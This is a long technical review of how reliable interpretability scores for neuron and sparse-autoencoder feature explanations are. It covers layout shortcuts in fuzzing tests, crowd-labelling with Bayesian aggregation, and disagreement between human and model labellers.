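Researchers often use such scores to compare designs of sparse autoencoder. Van der Ben and colleagues found that their four pipeline choices together accounted for more variance than the design did, for every measure and both models. Comparing four sources of variance with one favours this result, but the corpus alone sometimes accounted for more than the design. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the choice of corpus accounted for 50%. The differences between designs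 also varied by measure. On Pythia-160M, a standard autoencoder beat the "Matryoshka" design by 0.44 standard deviations in simulation but scored the same in fuzzing. Even a consistent difference would have limited practical meaning. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied 90 autoencoders and found only a weak rank correlation (0.30) between such scores and how well the features can steer a model's output.

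### A stable score can still be wrong

Van der Ben and colleagues measured reliability and make no claim about whether the scores are correct. This matters because a labeller's consistent errors do not lower the ICC. A scorer that always mistakes the verb "march" for a month will do so whether the concept is worded as "months of the year", "names of months" or "calendar months". The paraphrase test is also lenient, because Gemini Flash wrote the paraphrases that it then scored.

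Consistent errors can even raise the ICC. Suppose a feature's score is the sum of three unrelated parts: the true quality of its explanation, a bias that depends on how well the scorer understands that particular concept, and random noise. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.05 across features, the noise has one of 0.10 and there is no bias, then

ICC = 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.20

If the bias has a standard deviation of 0.15, the ICC becomes

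(0.05² + 0.15²) / (0.05² + 0.15² + 0.10²) = 0.71

The scores are now much more repeatable, but nine-tenths of the stable difference between features comes from the scorer handling some features better than others. Scoring them again with the same model would reproduce that part of the difference.

### Passing the test without the explanation

A scorer might also do well for reasons unrelated to the explanation. On Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests, the trivial rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models. The rule works because of how the software builds the passages.

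Chen examined 1,001 stored test runs by language-model scorers, covering 500 random features of GPT-2 small. A typical test has 20 active passages and 5 inactive ones. The software cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activation, so the peak falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of cases. It then marks every token with at least 30% of the peak activation, and the marked tokens nearly always include the ninth.

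An inactive passage has no activations to guide the marks, so the software places a set number of them at random. But because it resets the random-number generator for each passage, the marks land on the same positions in every inactive passage of a test. These positions seldom include the ninth token, so anyone who answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked will be right almost every time.

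Neuronpedia did not store the marks, but its stored activations determine the marks in active passages and the number of marks in inactive ones. Only the positions of the marks in inactive passages depend on details that Chen had to infer. If these positions are random, the rule's score falls to 0.880. This makes sense because inactive passages average 3.6 marks on 17 tokens, so about a fifth of them would have a mark on the ninth token by chance. The rule would then no longer be clearly better than the language models, beating them in only 523 of the 1,001 runs.

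Another rule avoids this uncertainty by ignoring positions and only counting marks. Inactive passages have more marks than active ones (3.6 against 1.9 on average), and all inactive passages in a test have the same number. Answering "no" when a passage has exactly that number scores 0.969.

Other test sets have similar flaws:

| Test material | Rule for answering "yes" | Rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
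| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | the centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | the number of marks is not the one used for inactive passages | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2-2B | the centre token has a mark | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2-2B | the number of marks is not the one used for inactive passages | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Passages built with delphi | the 25th token has no mark | 0.978 | none stored |

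The Gemma tests, which cover only 12 features, use longer passages in which the peak activation can fall anywhere. The centre token therefore reveals little about the right answer, but the number of marked tokens is still a clue. Delphi, an open-source scoring tool, always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in inactive passages. In the tests Chen built with Delphi, the explainer's input had also included 10 of the 50 test passages for each feature.

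Simulation has a related weakness, because a simulator can get much of its score by recognising active passages without identifying which tokens matter. In the 2023 project on GPT-2 XL, each neuron's test set combined its most active passages with random ones, and the published files list the five most active first. On 400 neurons, predicting full activity for every token of those five passages and none elsewhere gave an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 had no access to the order of the passages, so it could not have used this rule.

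Chen separates the two skills with an exact formula:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

Here r is the usual simulation score. The correlation within passages, r_w, measures whether the simulator picks the right tokens, and the correlation between passage averages, r_b, measures whether it picks the right passages. η² is the share of the variance in true activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A simulator that predicted each passage's average activation for every token in it would score exactly η. On the GPT-2 XL neurons, η averages 0.288, well above GPT-4's score.

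### Did the scorers use the shortcut?

The evidence that the language models rarely followed the centre-token rule comes from very few passages. The first 50 features provided each of three scorers with only 16 passages where the rule gives the wrong answer. In 11 of these, the feature was active but the centre token was unmarked, and the scorers correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. In the other 5, the centre token was marked but the feature was inactive, and all three scorers correctly rejected every passage. The scorers therefore went against the rule in 14 or 15 of the 16 cases.

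Scorers may still have used the number of marks, since they tended to be more accurate on features where the counting rule was also more accurate (a rank correlation of about 0.3). Alternatively, sharply defined features may be easier for both the scorers and the rule.

Chen also tested whether flawed passages change which features look best, using a commercial model called Jev as the simulator. For 49 features, Jev's scores on the stored passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on ordinary text, and 0.51 with the scores of a rule that always predicts activity on the centre token. These results did not meet the criterion, fixed in advance, for showing that the flaw had distorted the ranking. But the criterion was not very sensitive. In trials with artificial scores, it caught every distortion only when the centre rule's weight in the mixture was at least 0.7.

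Jev's average score was 0.478 on the stored passages and 0.331 on ordinary text, although the two sets also differed in passage length and in the mix of active and inactive passages. Scores from different pipelines are therefore hard to compare, even if each pipeline ranks features sensibly.

The language models in these tests date from 2023 to 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer labelling errors. But a better scorer would not fix the problems in the passages, and it would be harder to tell whether it was relying on the explanation or on the layout.

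### Two controls

Chen recommends reporting each score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation. Chen also recommends repeating the test with shuffled explanations, so that each feature gets another feature's description. These controls test different things, and Jev's results on the stored passages show why both are necessary.

Jev kept only 6% of its score on these passages when the explanations were shuffled, so it must have been using them. But the rule that always predicts the centre token, which uses no explanation, scored about 0.72, compared with Jev's 0.478. Even a score well above Jev's on these passages would therefore not be evidence of a good explanation.

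Shuffling can also reveal a scorer that uses a shortcut only some of the time. Suppose a fuzzing scorer follows the centre token on one passage in five and the explanation on the rest. With a shuffled explanation, the honest four-fifths of its answers are no better than guessing, and its balanced accuracy is

0.8 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 0.979 = 0.596

An honest scorer would get 0.5. The excess comes from activation-dependent errors, because the scorer accepts active passages that don't fit the description.

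Removing the shortcut is better still. A rule based on the marks alone can have a balanced accuracy of at most ½(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the marks in active and inactive passages. TV is 0 if the marks follow the same distribution in both and 1 if they never coincide. Copying the marks of a randomly chosen active passage onto each inactive one makes TV zero, so no such rule can do better than chance. Chen derived this remedy but did not build a test that uses it.

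For simulation, Chen did build a cleaner test by cutting passages from ordinary web text so that the peak could fall anywhere:

| Predictions | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev with the real explanation | 0.331 |
| Jev with a shuffled explanation | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the real explanation | 0.194 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with a shuffled explanation | 0.019 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |

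Most of Jev's score (0.285 of the 0.331) came from picking the right tokens within a passage. Both models clearly use the explanations here, but the controls don't show that they apply them correctly, since a scorer that mistakes the verb "march" for a month would pass both controls.

A scorer trained on flawed passages can learn the flaw. Chen trained a small model to predict activity from an explanation and a stored passage, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438. On ordinary text, the score of the model trained with explanations dropped to 0.193.

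### Failures that a score can miss

When an explanation fails, the right fix depends on the cause. A better prompt may help if the explainer overlooked a pattern, but not if the feature has none. Kim and colleagues built a visual tool that lets people sort features by the cause of the failure. They tried it on all 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B, with descriptions from three explainers and three automatic scores for each description.

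Three researchers with interpretability experience each spent about two hours labelling between 138 and 168 features or pairs of features by hand. A classifier trained on these labels then sorted the rest. The last column gives the lowest and highest totals among the three.

| Category | Meaning | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | the descriptions match the passages | 7,319–8,403 |
| Noisy activation | the active passages have no coherent pattern | 7,123–7,613 |
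| Missed syntax | the explainers overlooked a surface pattern, such as a word ending | 70–1,187 |
| Missed context | the explainers overlooked a topic, domain or tone | 243–731 |
| Incoherent splitting | two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 18–57 |

Kim and colleagues attribute noisy activation and incoherent splitting to the autoencoder, and the two "missed" categories to the explainers. They have no category for the scorer's errors because the experts judged the descriptions directly against the passages.

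By this count, most failures lie in the features, whereas Li and colleagues traced the largest group of zeros to bad labels. But Li and colleagues started from disagreements between two descriptions, so they were bound to find many cases in which one was bad. Kim and colleagues' experts judged from 20 passages whether a feature had a pattern, and any pattern they missed would count as noise. Kim and colleagues also concede that features with several unrelated meanings may need their own category.

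To compare the experts with scores alone, a researcher on the project labelled 233 of the features more carefully, with reasons suggested by a language model. Sorting by automatic scores identified only 10% of the noisy features and passed 58% as well-explained. The experts identified between 67% and 87% of the noisy features in their sessions. The automatic method's pass mark was lenient, an average score of 0.35 on tests where guessing gives 0.5. A stricter one would have passed fewer noisy features.

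The experts' advantage came from looking at passages, and it largely disappeared when the classifier extended their judgements. The experts' own labels had an average F1-score of 0.60 to 0.65 across the five categories, compared with only 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. Almost all the labels counted in the table came from the classifier, so the split between missed syntax and missed context in particular is little more than a guess.

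No test that considers one feature at a time can detect incoherent splitting. One expert found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently never on "state", which had its own feature. Both features were described accurately, and the expert noticed the problem only when comparing the passages on which each was active.

The experts also made mistakes. One read the explainers' suggestion, "missing", before looking at the passages, found few that seemed to match, and rejected the explanation. On a second look, the same expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. The expert later reversed two other rejections in the same way.

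## People as labellers: crowd ratings and how to combine them

Crowd workers can judge almost any phrase, including those that no dataset covers, but they make many mistakes and charge for every answer. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) sought a reliable score from them at a reasonable cost. In their study, a Mechanical Turk worker sees an explanation and 15 images and selects those that show the concept. The worker earns $0.05 for about 15 seconds' work and the site charges another $0.01, so each of the 15 labels costs $0.004.

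### Choosing which images to rate

Earlier crowd studies usually showed workers only the images that most strongly activate a feature. This method measures only recall, which Oikarinen and colleagues showed cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal".

Rating every image would solve this, but three ratings for each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set cost $600 for a single explanation of one neuron. Rating a random sample is cheaper, but the sample contains very few examples of a rare concept. If 100 of 10,000 pictures show a lizard, a random sample of 180 contains about two of them on average, and one such sample in six contains none.

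Importance sampling avoids this problem by drawing informative images more often and correcting for the uneven sampling afterwards. Correlation is the average of āᵢ · c̄ᵢ over all images, where āᵢ is the activation on image i and c̄ᵢ is the label, each with its mean subtracted and then divided by its standard deviation. For a feature that is active on exactly the 100 lizards, the product is 99 for each lizard and 0.01 for every other image, so the lizards account for 99% of the total. The estimate varies least if each image's chance of selection is proportional to the size of its product.

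Nobody knows the true labels before the study, so SigLIP's estimates take their place. To guard against SigLIP's mistakes, one draw in five ignores them and picks any image at random:

q(x) = 0.8 · q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 · p(x)

where p(x) is the same for all images. Each rated image then gets the weight p(x)/q(x). If SigLIP recognised every lizard, about four-fifths of the draws would be lizards. Each of those would count as about 1/79 of an image, and each draw of another picture would count as nearly five.

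How much guided sampling helps depends on how well SigLIP detects the concept. In a simulated test with 180 images per neuron, it cut the average error from 68% of the true correlation under random sampling to 9% for the 1,059 neurons whose concepts SigLIP detected almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.99). For the 217 neurons where SigLIP was little better than chance, the error barely changed, from 27.1% to 26.8%, so a bad guide does no obvious harm. Sampling images in proportion to the square of their activation, which needs no guide model, also beat random sampling, though by less.

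The weights recover the correlation that the workers' labels would have over the whole dataset. They can't correct the labels themselves.

### How often workers are wrong

The 13% error rate in the lizard examples comes from the 2025 version of the study, which tested workers on five neurons with 300 images and nine raters per image. The published version used ten ResNet-50 neurons with 600 images each, again with nine raters per image, and the estimated error rate rose to about 23%. At that rate, a perfect feature for a concept in 1% of images would have a correlation of 0.13 with a single worker's labels, instead of 0.21.

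Both figures depend on ImageNet's labels being correct. Oikarinen and colleagues chose classes that seemed fairly unambiguous, but ImageNet has its own errors, so the workers were probably right in some of the cases counted as errors. On the other hand, the workers were experienced, each with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, and all were based in the United States.

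More careful raters agree with each other much more. Three of the researchers each rated 150 images for the same ten neurons and reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.774, compared with 0.395 for the workers. (A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.) In the main study, where the explanations came from automatic methods, the workers' kappa was only 0.274 for one network and 0.191 for the other. Some explanations, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", were hard to apply.

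Workers also can't reliably label concepts they don't know. If a feature responds to iguanas and most workers can't tell an iguana from other lizards, their labels will be poor for "iguana" but good for "lizard", so "lizard" may score higher even though it is less exact. Oikarinen and colleagues accept that crowd ratings may favour simple descriptions for this reason, and suggest that specialised subjects may need expert raters.

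### Average, majority or Bayes' rule

With several ratings per image, one can use the share of workers who said "yes" as the label, or take a majority vote. The third option is Bayes' rule, which calculates the probability that the concept is present from the votes, the workers' error rate η and a prior π₀, the probability before anyone has voted. If y workers said "yes" and n said "no",

P(present | votes) = π₀(1−η)^y η^n / [ π₀(1−η)^y η^n + (1−π₀) η^y (1−η)^n ]

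This probability becomes the label. Suppose π₀ is 1%, η is 13% and two workers both said "yes". The chance that a picture shows a lizard and gets both votes is 0.01 × 0.87² = 0.0076. The chance that it doesn't show one and gets both votes is 0.99 × 0.13² = 0.0167. The probability that the picture shows a lizard is therefore 0.0076 / (0.0076 + 0.0167), or about 31%. A third "yes" raises it to about 75%.

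With three workers, the methods give the following labels. The last column uses the settings of the published study.

| "Yes" votes | Average | Majority | Bayes (1% prior, 13% error) | Bayes (5% prior, 23% error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | below 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The main difference is in the two-to-one votes. At 13% error, about 470 of the 10,000 pictures would get exactly two "yes" votes, and only 30 of those would show a lizard. Majority voting counts all 470 as lizards, while Bayes' rule nearly ignores them. Since false positives do most of the damage when a concept is rare, this has a large effect on the correlation for a perfect feature. The figures below assume that workers err independently and that they rate every image:

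| Labels for a concept in 1% of images | 13% error | 23% error |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Average of three | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Majority of three | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Bayes' rule with three and a 1% prior | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The prior needn't be exact. With a 5% prior, the last figure would be 0.35 instead of 0.36, because changing the prior mostly rescales the labels, and rescaling doesn't affect correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues found that any value between 2% and 20% worked well in their test.

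They call such a prior uniform because it is the same for every image. They also tried setting each image's prior to SigLIP's estimate of the probability that the concept is present. An image with a high estimate for "lizard" then needs fewer votes. In a simulation with 23% error, this method needed between a tenth and a half as many raters as the best simple method to reach the same accuracy.

### What the savings amount to

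In the published study, Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that guided sampling gives a saving of about 13-fold and combining ratings with Bayes' rule gives another 3-fold, or about 40-fold together. They had reported about 30-fold and 5-fold in the 2025 version, so the published figures are more cautious. They also collected more data for each explanation in the published study, with three ratings for each of 180 images instead of two ratings for each of 90.

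At that size, one explanation costs $2.16 to score, and the main study's 1,000 explanations cost $2,160 instead of an estimated $90,000. But the scores are still rough. In the test with known labels, the expected error was about 25% of the true correlation when using the uniform prior and about 20% when using SigLIP's.

### Five explanation methods compared

The main study compared explanations for 100 random neurons in each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. The explanations came from five methods:

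- Linear Explanations, here limited to one concept per neuron, with labels from SigLIP;
- CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP as its labeller;
- INVERT, which picks the concept whose labels in an annotated dataset best match the activations;
- Describe-and-Dissect, in which a language model writes candidate descriptions from captions of the top images;
- MAIA, in which a multimodal language model runs its own experiments on a neuron.

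The table gives the average correlation for each way of combining the ratings. Standard errors are between 0.005 and 0.011 for ResNet-50 and between 0.012 and 0.021 for ViT-B-16.

| Method | ResNet-50, majority | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT, majority | ViT, uniform prior | ViT, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.121 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
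| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.075 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations had the highest average in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. The two methods based on language models concentrate on the images that activate a neuron most, and their descriptions were often too specific. MAIA was also expensive, at $65 for the 100 ResNet-50 neurons and $116 for the others.

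All the averages are low, partly because many ResNet-50 neurons respond to more than one concept (one responds to both trains and invertebrates). The labels must also lower the scores, because by the calculation above, even a perfect explanation of a concept present in 1% of images would score only about 0.35 with three workers and a uniform prior.

If workers made independent errors, switching from majority voting to Bayes' rule with a uniform prior should have raised the scores for rare concepts by well over half. Compared with the majority columns, the scores hardly changed for ResNet-50 and fell for ViT-B-16. The gain would be smaller for common concepts, which may be part of the explanation. We would also expect these results if workers tend to make the same mistakes, because three matching votes would then be weaker evidence.

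### Does SigLIP's prior favour some methods?

Replacing the uniform prior with SigLIP's raised every score in the table, but by different amounts. On ResNet-50, INVERT moved from fourth place to second. On ViT-B-16, MAIA rose from last to third and Describe-and-Dissect fell from third to last. All scores also rose in the 2025 version. There, on ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect rose from 0.158 to 0.166 but dropped from second to third because CLIP-Dissect rose from 0.150 to 0.182. The gaps between these two methods, 0.008 before and 0.016 after, mean little given standard errors of 0.010 to 0.013, so chance could account for the swap.

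The prior is still a concern because it can outweigh the votes. For example, SigLIP might give "duck" a probability of 70% for a picture of a pond without ducks. If two of three workers correctly say "no", Bayes' rule with an error rate of 23% still gives "duck" a probability of 41%, compared with 1.5% under the uniform prior of 5%. Conversely, if SigLIP gives a concept a probability of 0.1%, three "yes" votes raise it to only 3.6%.

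If a method uses SigLIP to find its explanations, it will choose "duck" for some water features because SigLIP falsely detects ducks on empty ponds. The prior then brings the same false detections into the test. The study used different sizes of SigLIP for the prior and for Linear Explanations, but models from one family probably share many mistakes. CLIP also learned from captioned images, so CLIP-Dissect could benefit from shared mistakes too, though probably less.

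The results only partly fit this suspicion. Linear Explanations had the largest absolute gain on both networks, and its score on ViT-B-16 more than doubled. But MAIA's score on ViT-B-16 also more than doubled, although MAIA relies on GPT-4o, and INVERT, which uses dataset labels, had the largest proportional gain on ResNet-50. A more accurate prior would also produce unequal gains without favouring any method, because it removes more of the loss from labelling errors for some concepts than for others.

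The main evidence for the prior is its lower error in the test with known labels. In that test, SigLIP alone did about as well as 800 human ratings with the uniform prior, or 100 with SigLIP's prior. Combining human ratings with SigLIP's prior worked best between about 100 and 1,000 ratings, which includes the 540 per explanation in the main study. With more than 1,000 ratings, the uniform prior did better, presumably because SigLIP's mistakes had become the larger source of error. However, the test used ImageNet classes, which SigLIP recognises well. The prior's advantage might be smaller for a phrase like "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", which MAIA proposed for one ResNet-50 neuron.

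Oikarinen and colleagues also argue that the overall order of the methods is stable. This is clearly true of first place, which Linear Explanations kept with the uniform prior. The size of its lead is less certain. Its advantage over CLIP-Dissect was statistically significant on both networks with SigLIP's prior, but on neither with the uniform prior (p = 0.06 and p = 0.43). Replacing SigLIP with its successor, SigLIP 2, gave very similar results, but this is a weak check because the two models are closely related. A prior from a model unrelated to any of the five methods would be a better check.

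Some support comes from a test that used neither crowd labels nor SigLIP's prior. For each class in several other datasets, Oikarinen and colleagues picked the ResNet-50 neuron whose explanation was most similar to the class name, then measured how well that neuron detected the class. Linear Explanations had the highest average AUC on all three datasets, although on Places365, a collection of scenes, it led CLIP-Dissect by only 0.727 to 0.726. The test did not include MAIA.

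SigLIP also influenced the comparison before any worker saw an image, because Oikarinen and colleagues used its labels to choose the five methods from a larger group. Network Dissection, for example, scored 0.124 on ResNet-50 and 0.034 on ViT-B-16 and was excluded. This step could have excluded a method that people would have rated highly but that scored poorly under SigLIP's labels.

### One error rate for everyone

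Whatever the prior, the calculation assumes that every worker has the same chance of error on every image and concept, and that misses are as likely as false positives. It also assumes that the workers' errors are independent.

The workers' agreement in the test suggests that their errors are not independent. Two workers who each err independently 23% of the time would disagree on 2 × 0.23 × 0.77 = 35% of images. Workers who answered at random would disagree on at most 50%, so kappa could be at most 1 − 0.35/0.50, or about 0.29. The observed kappa was 0.395, so the workers must be making many of their mistakes on the same images, on the same concepts or in the same direction.

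Oikarinen and colleagues also tried giving each combination of image and concept its own error rate. The distribution that best fitted the workers' ratings had the same average of 23% but was very spread out. For about one combination in eight, the error rate was above one half, so most workers would give the wrong answer. Despite fitting the ratings better, this model produced slightly less accurate scores than the single rate. They are not sure why, but suggest that even nine ratings are too few to estimate the error rate for an individual image.

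Adding workers doesn't correct a mistake that most of them make. If 80% of workers mistake a newt for a lizard, about seven out of nine would answer "yes", and Bayes' rule with a 1% prior and a 23% error rate would put the probability of a lizard at 81%. If the feature is also active on newts, these errors are activation-dependent, and "lizard" gets too high a score. Latent-class models can estimate separate rates of misses and false positives for each rater, but they would still infer the wrong label when nearly all raters make the same mistake.

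## What disagreement between labellers reveals

Comparing labellers with one another requires neither true labels nor the estimate of labeller error rates needed to combine ratings with Bayes' rule. The most direct test is to change the labeller, keep the neuron and images the same, and check whether the explanation changes.

### Swapping the labeller

In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin did this for the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The images came from ADE20K, whose annotators were one labeller. The other was CAT-Seg, an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which takes an image and any list of names and labels each pixel with one of those names. They gave it ADE20K's list of 150 concepts, so both labellers used the same vocabulary.

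La Rosa and Gilpin divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and searched for the best explanation of each range. An explanation could combine up to three concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT, much like those of Mu and Andreas.

| Activation range | IoU, human labels | IoU, CAT-Seg labels | Concepts in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
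| 3 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

In the strongest range, 44% of the concepts differed, although the average IoU was nearly the same. The high agreement in the weakest range means little, because the search in that range often falls back on a standard formula when nothing fits the activations. The two labellers' standard formulas differed by only one concept ("building" or "person").

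Explanations can differ even when their scores are equal, because each search picks the concept that best fits its own labeller's labels. In one of the paper's examples, the human labels led to "cdplayer" and CAT-Seg's to "videoplayer". Suppose a neuron is active on 100 images of media players. The annotators call 70 of them CD players and 30 video players, while the model calls 35 CD players and 65 video players. The search then picks "CD player" with the annotators' labels, at an IoU of 0.70, and "video player" with the model's, at an IoU of 0.65.

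Average human ratings did not differ between the two sets of explanations either. La Rosa and Gilpin asked 100 people to rate, from 1 (none) to 5 (all), how many of an explanation's concepts appeared in the regions where the neuron was active. Both sets averaged 3.53. The sets covered different neurons, so only their averages can be compared.

Averages also hid changes in individual features when van der Ben and colleagues varied the text instead of the labeller. But averages can change too. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, replacing SigLIP with CLIP lowered the average correlation for ResNet-50 neurons from 0.377 to 0.324. Cutting the list of candidates from 8,438 to 1,000 lowered it less, to 0.338.

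When two labellers are compared on different images, the cause of a disagreement is hard to find. When Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced ADE20K with Pascal, another annotated collection, 69 of 123 neurons got a very different concept. Only 7 of the 69 seemed to respond to both concepts, with an IoU above 0.04 for each. But the two collections differ in their photographs as well as their labels, so the result can't be attributed to the labellers.

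### Why the labellers disagreed

Some of the disagreements between the annotators and CAT-Seg came from plain mistakes. CAT-Seg often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines, for example. La Rosa and Gilpin consider such mistakes easy to spot by looking at the images behind an explanation.

La Rosa and Gilpin found that differences in level of detail were more common and harder to notice. "Cdplayer" and "videoplayer" probably both stand for a more general "media player", which was not on the list. A list that mixes levels of detail can also create such disagreements. If it contains both "animal" and "cat", CAT-Seg has to choose one of them for every cat, and either choice is correct. They therefore recommend a separate list for each level of detail.

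A third cause is a concept missing from the vocabulary. CAT-Seg has to label every pixel with a name from the list, so it mislabels anything the list doesn't cover. Two labellers may substitute different names for a missing concept, or the same one. For the neuron that seemed to respond to shop windows, both the human labels and CAT-Seg's led to related concepts such as "trade name", so comparing the labellers would not have exposed the problem.

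To estimate how common these causes were, La Rosa and Gilpin looked up each pair of differing concepts in WordNet. If the two shared a category that was not too general ("furniture" was excluded, for instance), the researchers merged the concepts and ran the search again. Three rounds reduced the 150 concepts to 101. They sorted the remaining pairs by how often the two concepts appeared together in images that matched the explanation.

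| Relation between the differing concepts | Share of all concepts |
|---|---|
| WordNet has a suitable common category | 4% |
| They appear together in more than 75% of the images | 8% |
| They appear together in 50% to 75% of the images | 17% |
| They appear together less often or never | 19% |

(The shares add up to 48%, slightly more than the 44% that differed in the strongest range, so they are best read as approximate.)

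La Rosa and Gilpin attribute the first two rows, 12% in total, to granularity. This is convincing for "mountain" and "hill", which can name the same thing, but less so for another of their examples, "traffic light" and "road", which are different things that share a scene. A labeller that confuses them makes an error of context, like marking ducks on empty water. However, the lower rows may also include some differences in granularity, because WordNet offered no way to merge "cushion" and "pillow".

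The paper attributes the remaining 36% to the limits of the concept list. Labelling mistakes would also end up in these rows, but the paper gives no separate figure for them. The cause matters because mistakes need better labels, differences in granularity need merged concepts, and gaps in the list need new concepts.

### "Pool table" in a bird classifier

Labellers can also agree on an explanation of little use. La Rosa and Gilpin examined a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species. They had no suitable human annotations for the bird photographs, so they tried the annotated scenes of ADE20K. In the strongest activation range, the explanations included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. These were among the best scores in that range, where the average was 0.052.

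The labels may have been correct, since some of the scenes do show pool tables. But the classifier had learned only from pictures of birds, so its response to a pool table explains little about how it recognises birds. Another accurate labeller would have given the same labels for the same images.

La Rosa and Gilpin then used the bird photographs with labels from CAT-Seg and got explanations in terms of species, colours and body parts. Participants rated these much more relevant to the task (4.30 out of 5, compared with 1.51). Ratings of how well the concepts matched the active regions were close, at 3.32 and 3.17. A good match between an explanation and the activations is therefore no evidence that the images were suitable.

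### Keeping the disagreement in the score

The following procedure keeps the disagreement between labellers, which a majority vote discards. Researchers have used the parts of this procedure in other fields, but the whole procedure is a proposal for neuron explanations.

The first step is to give each input a soft label, which is the share of labellers who say that the concept is present. If three out of five say "yes", the soft label is 0.6 instead of 1. Correlation works with soft labels without any change. For a feature that is either active (a = 1) or inactive (a = 0), IoU becomes

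soft IoU = Σ min(aᵢ, sᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the soft label of input i. With ordinary labels of 0 and 1, this is the usual IoU.

Soft labels resemble the averaged crowd ratings described earlier but can serve a different purpose. Bayes' rule treats the votes as evidence about a hidden true answer, whereas *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) takes the distribution of human answers as the target. If half of all people call a wide cup a bowl, 0.5 is the correct label for "bowl". For a rare and clear-cut concept like "lizard", Bayes' rule is still better.

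The second step is to calculate the score separately under each labeller and report the range. In the media-player example, suppose that the annotators also use the name "CD player" for all 35 images to which the model gives it. Adding "media player" to the candidates gives these scores:

| Candidate | IoU, annotators | IoU, model | Soft IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD player | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| video player | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
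| media player | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without "media player", the soft scores slightly favour "CD player", but the ranges, 0.35–0.70 and 0.30–0.65, show that the top-scoring concept depends on the labeller. The true score can lie outside these ranges if all the labellers make the same mistake, so they are not confidence intervals.

### Sending disputed inputs to experts

The third step is to have experts label the inputs that are both disputed and likely to change the ranking. A common measure of dispute is vote entropy. If a share p of the labellers say "yes",

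H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1−p) · log₂(1−p)

The entropy of the labellers' votes, in bits, is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes are evenly split between two options. With five labellers, a four-to-one vote gives 0.72 and a three-to-two vote gives 0.97.

How much changing a label affects the ranking depends on whether the image is active. Under the model's labels, "CD player" has an IoU of 35/100. Adding the label to one more active image raises this to 36/100, an increase of 0.01, while adding it to an inactive image lowers it to 35/101, a decrease of about 0.0035. It is therefore usually most useful for an expert to check disputed, active images that involve one of the leading candidates. There are 35 such images here, and an expert who looks at them may well suggest "media player".

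If experts reviewed only images where the feature is active, they would correct missed cases there but not elsewhere. The remaining errors would then depend on activation, which could make the score too high. The experts should therefore also review some randomly chosen inactive images, with weights that correct for the uneven selection.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested expert review of disputed cases on transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Six language models sorted 6,595 tutors' remarks into 30 categories, using a first draft of written instructions. Two education experts then labelled 120 disputed remarks and gave their reasons, without seeing the models' answers. This took each of them just under three hours. Another language model used their answers to revise the instructions, and the original six models applied the new version to 4,032 other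 remarks.

| Instructions given to the models | Agreement with expert labels |
|---|---|
| First draft | 53.4% |
| Revised by a language model without the experts | 53.1% |
| Revised by the experts themselves over six months | 57.8% |
| Revised using experts' answers to questions about the disputes | 60.5% |
| Revised using the 120 labels and reasons | 64.9% |

The disagreements were of no use until the experts resolved them. The three hours understate the total effort, because the same experts had already been working on the project for months. Every form of expert help in the comparison started from disputed remarks, so the table doesn't show how much better this was than choosing remarks at random.

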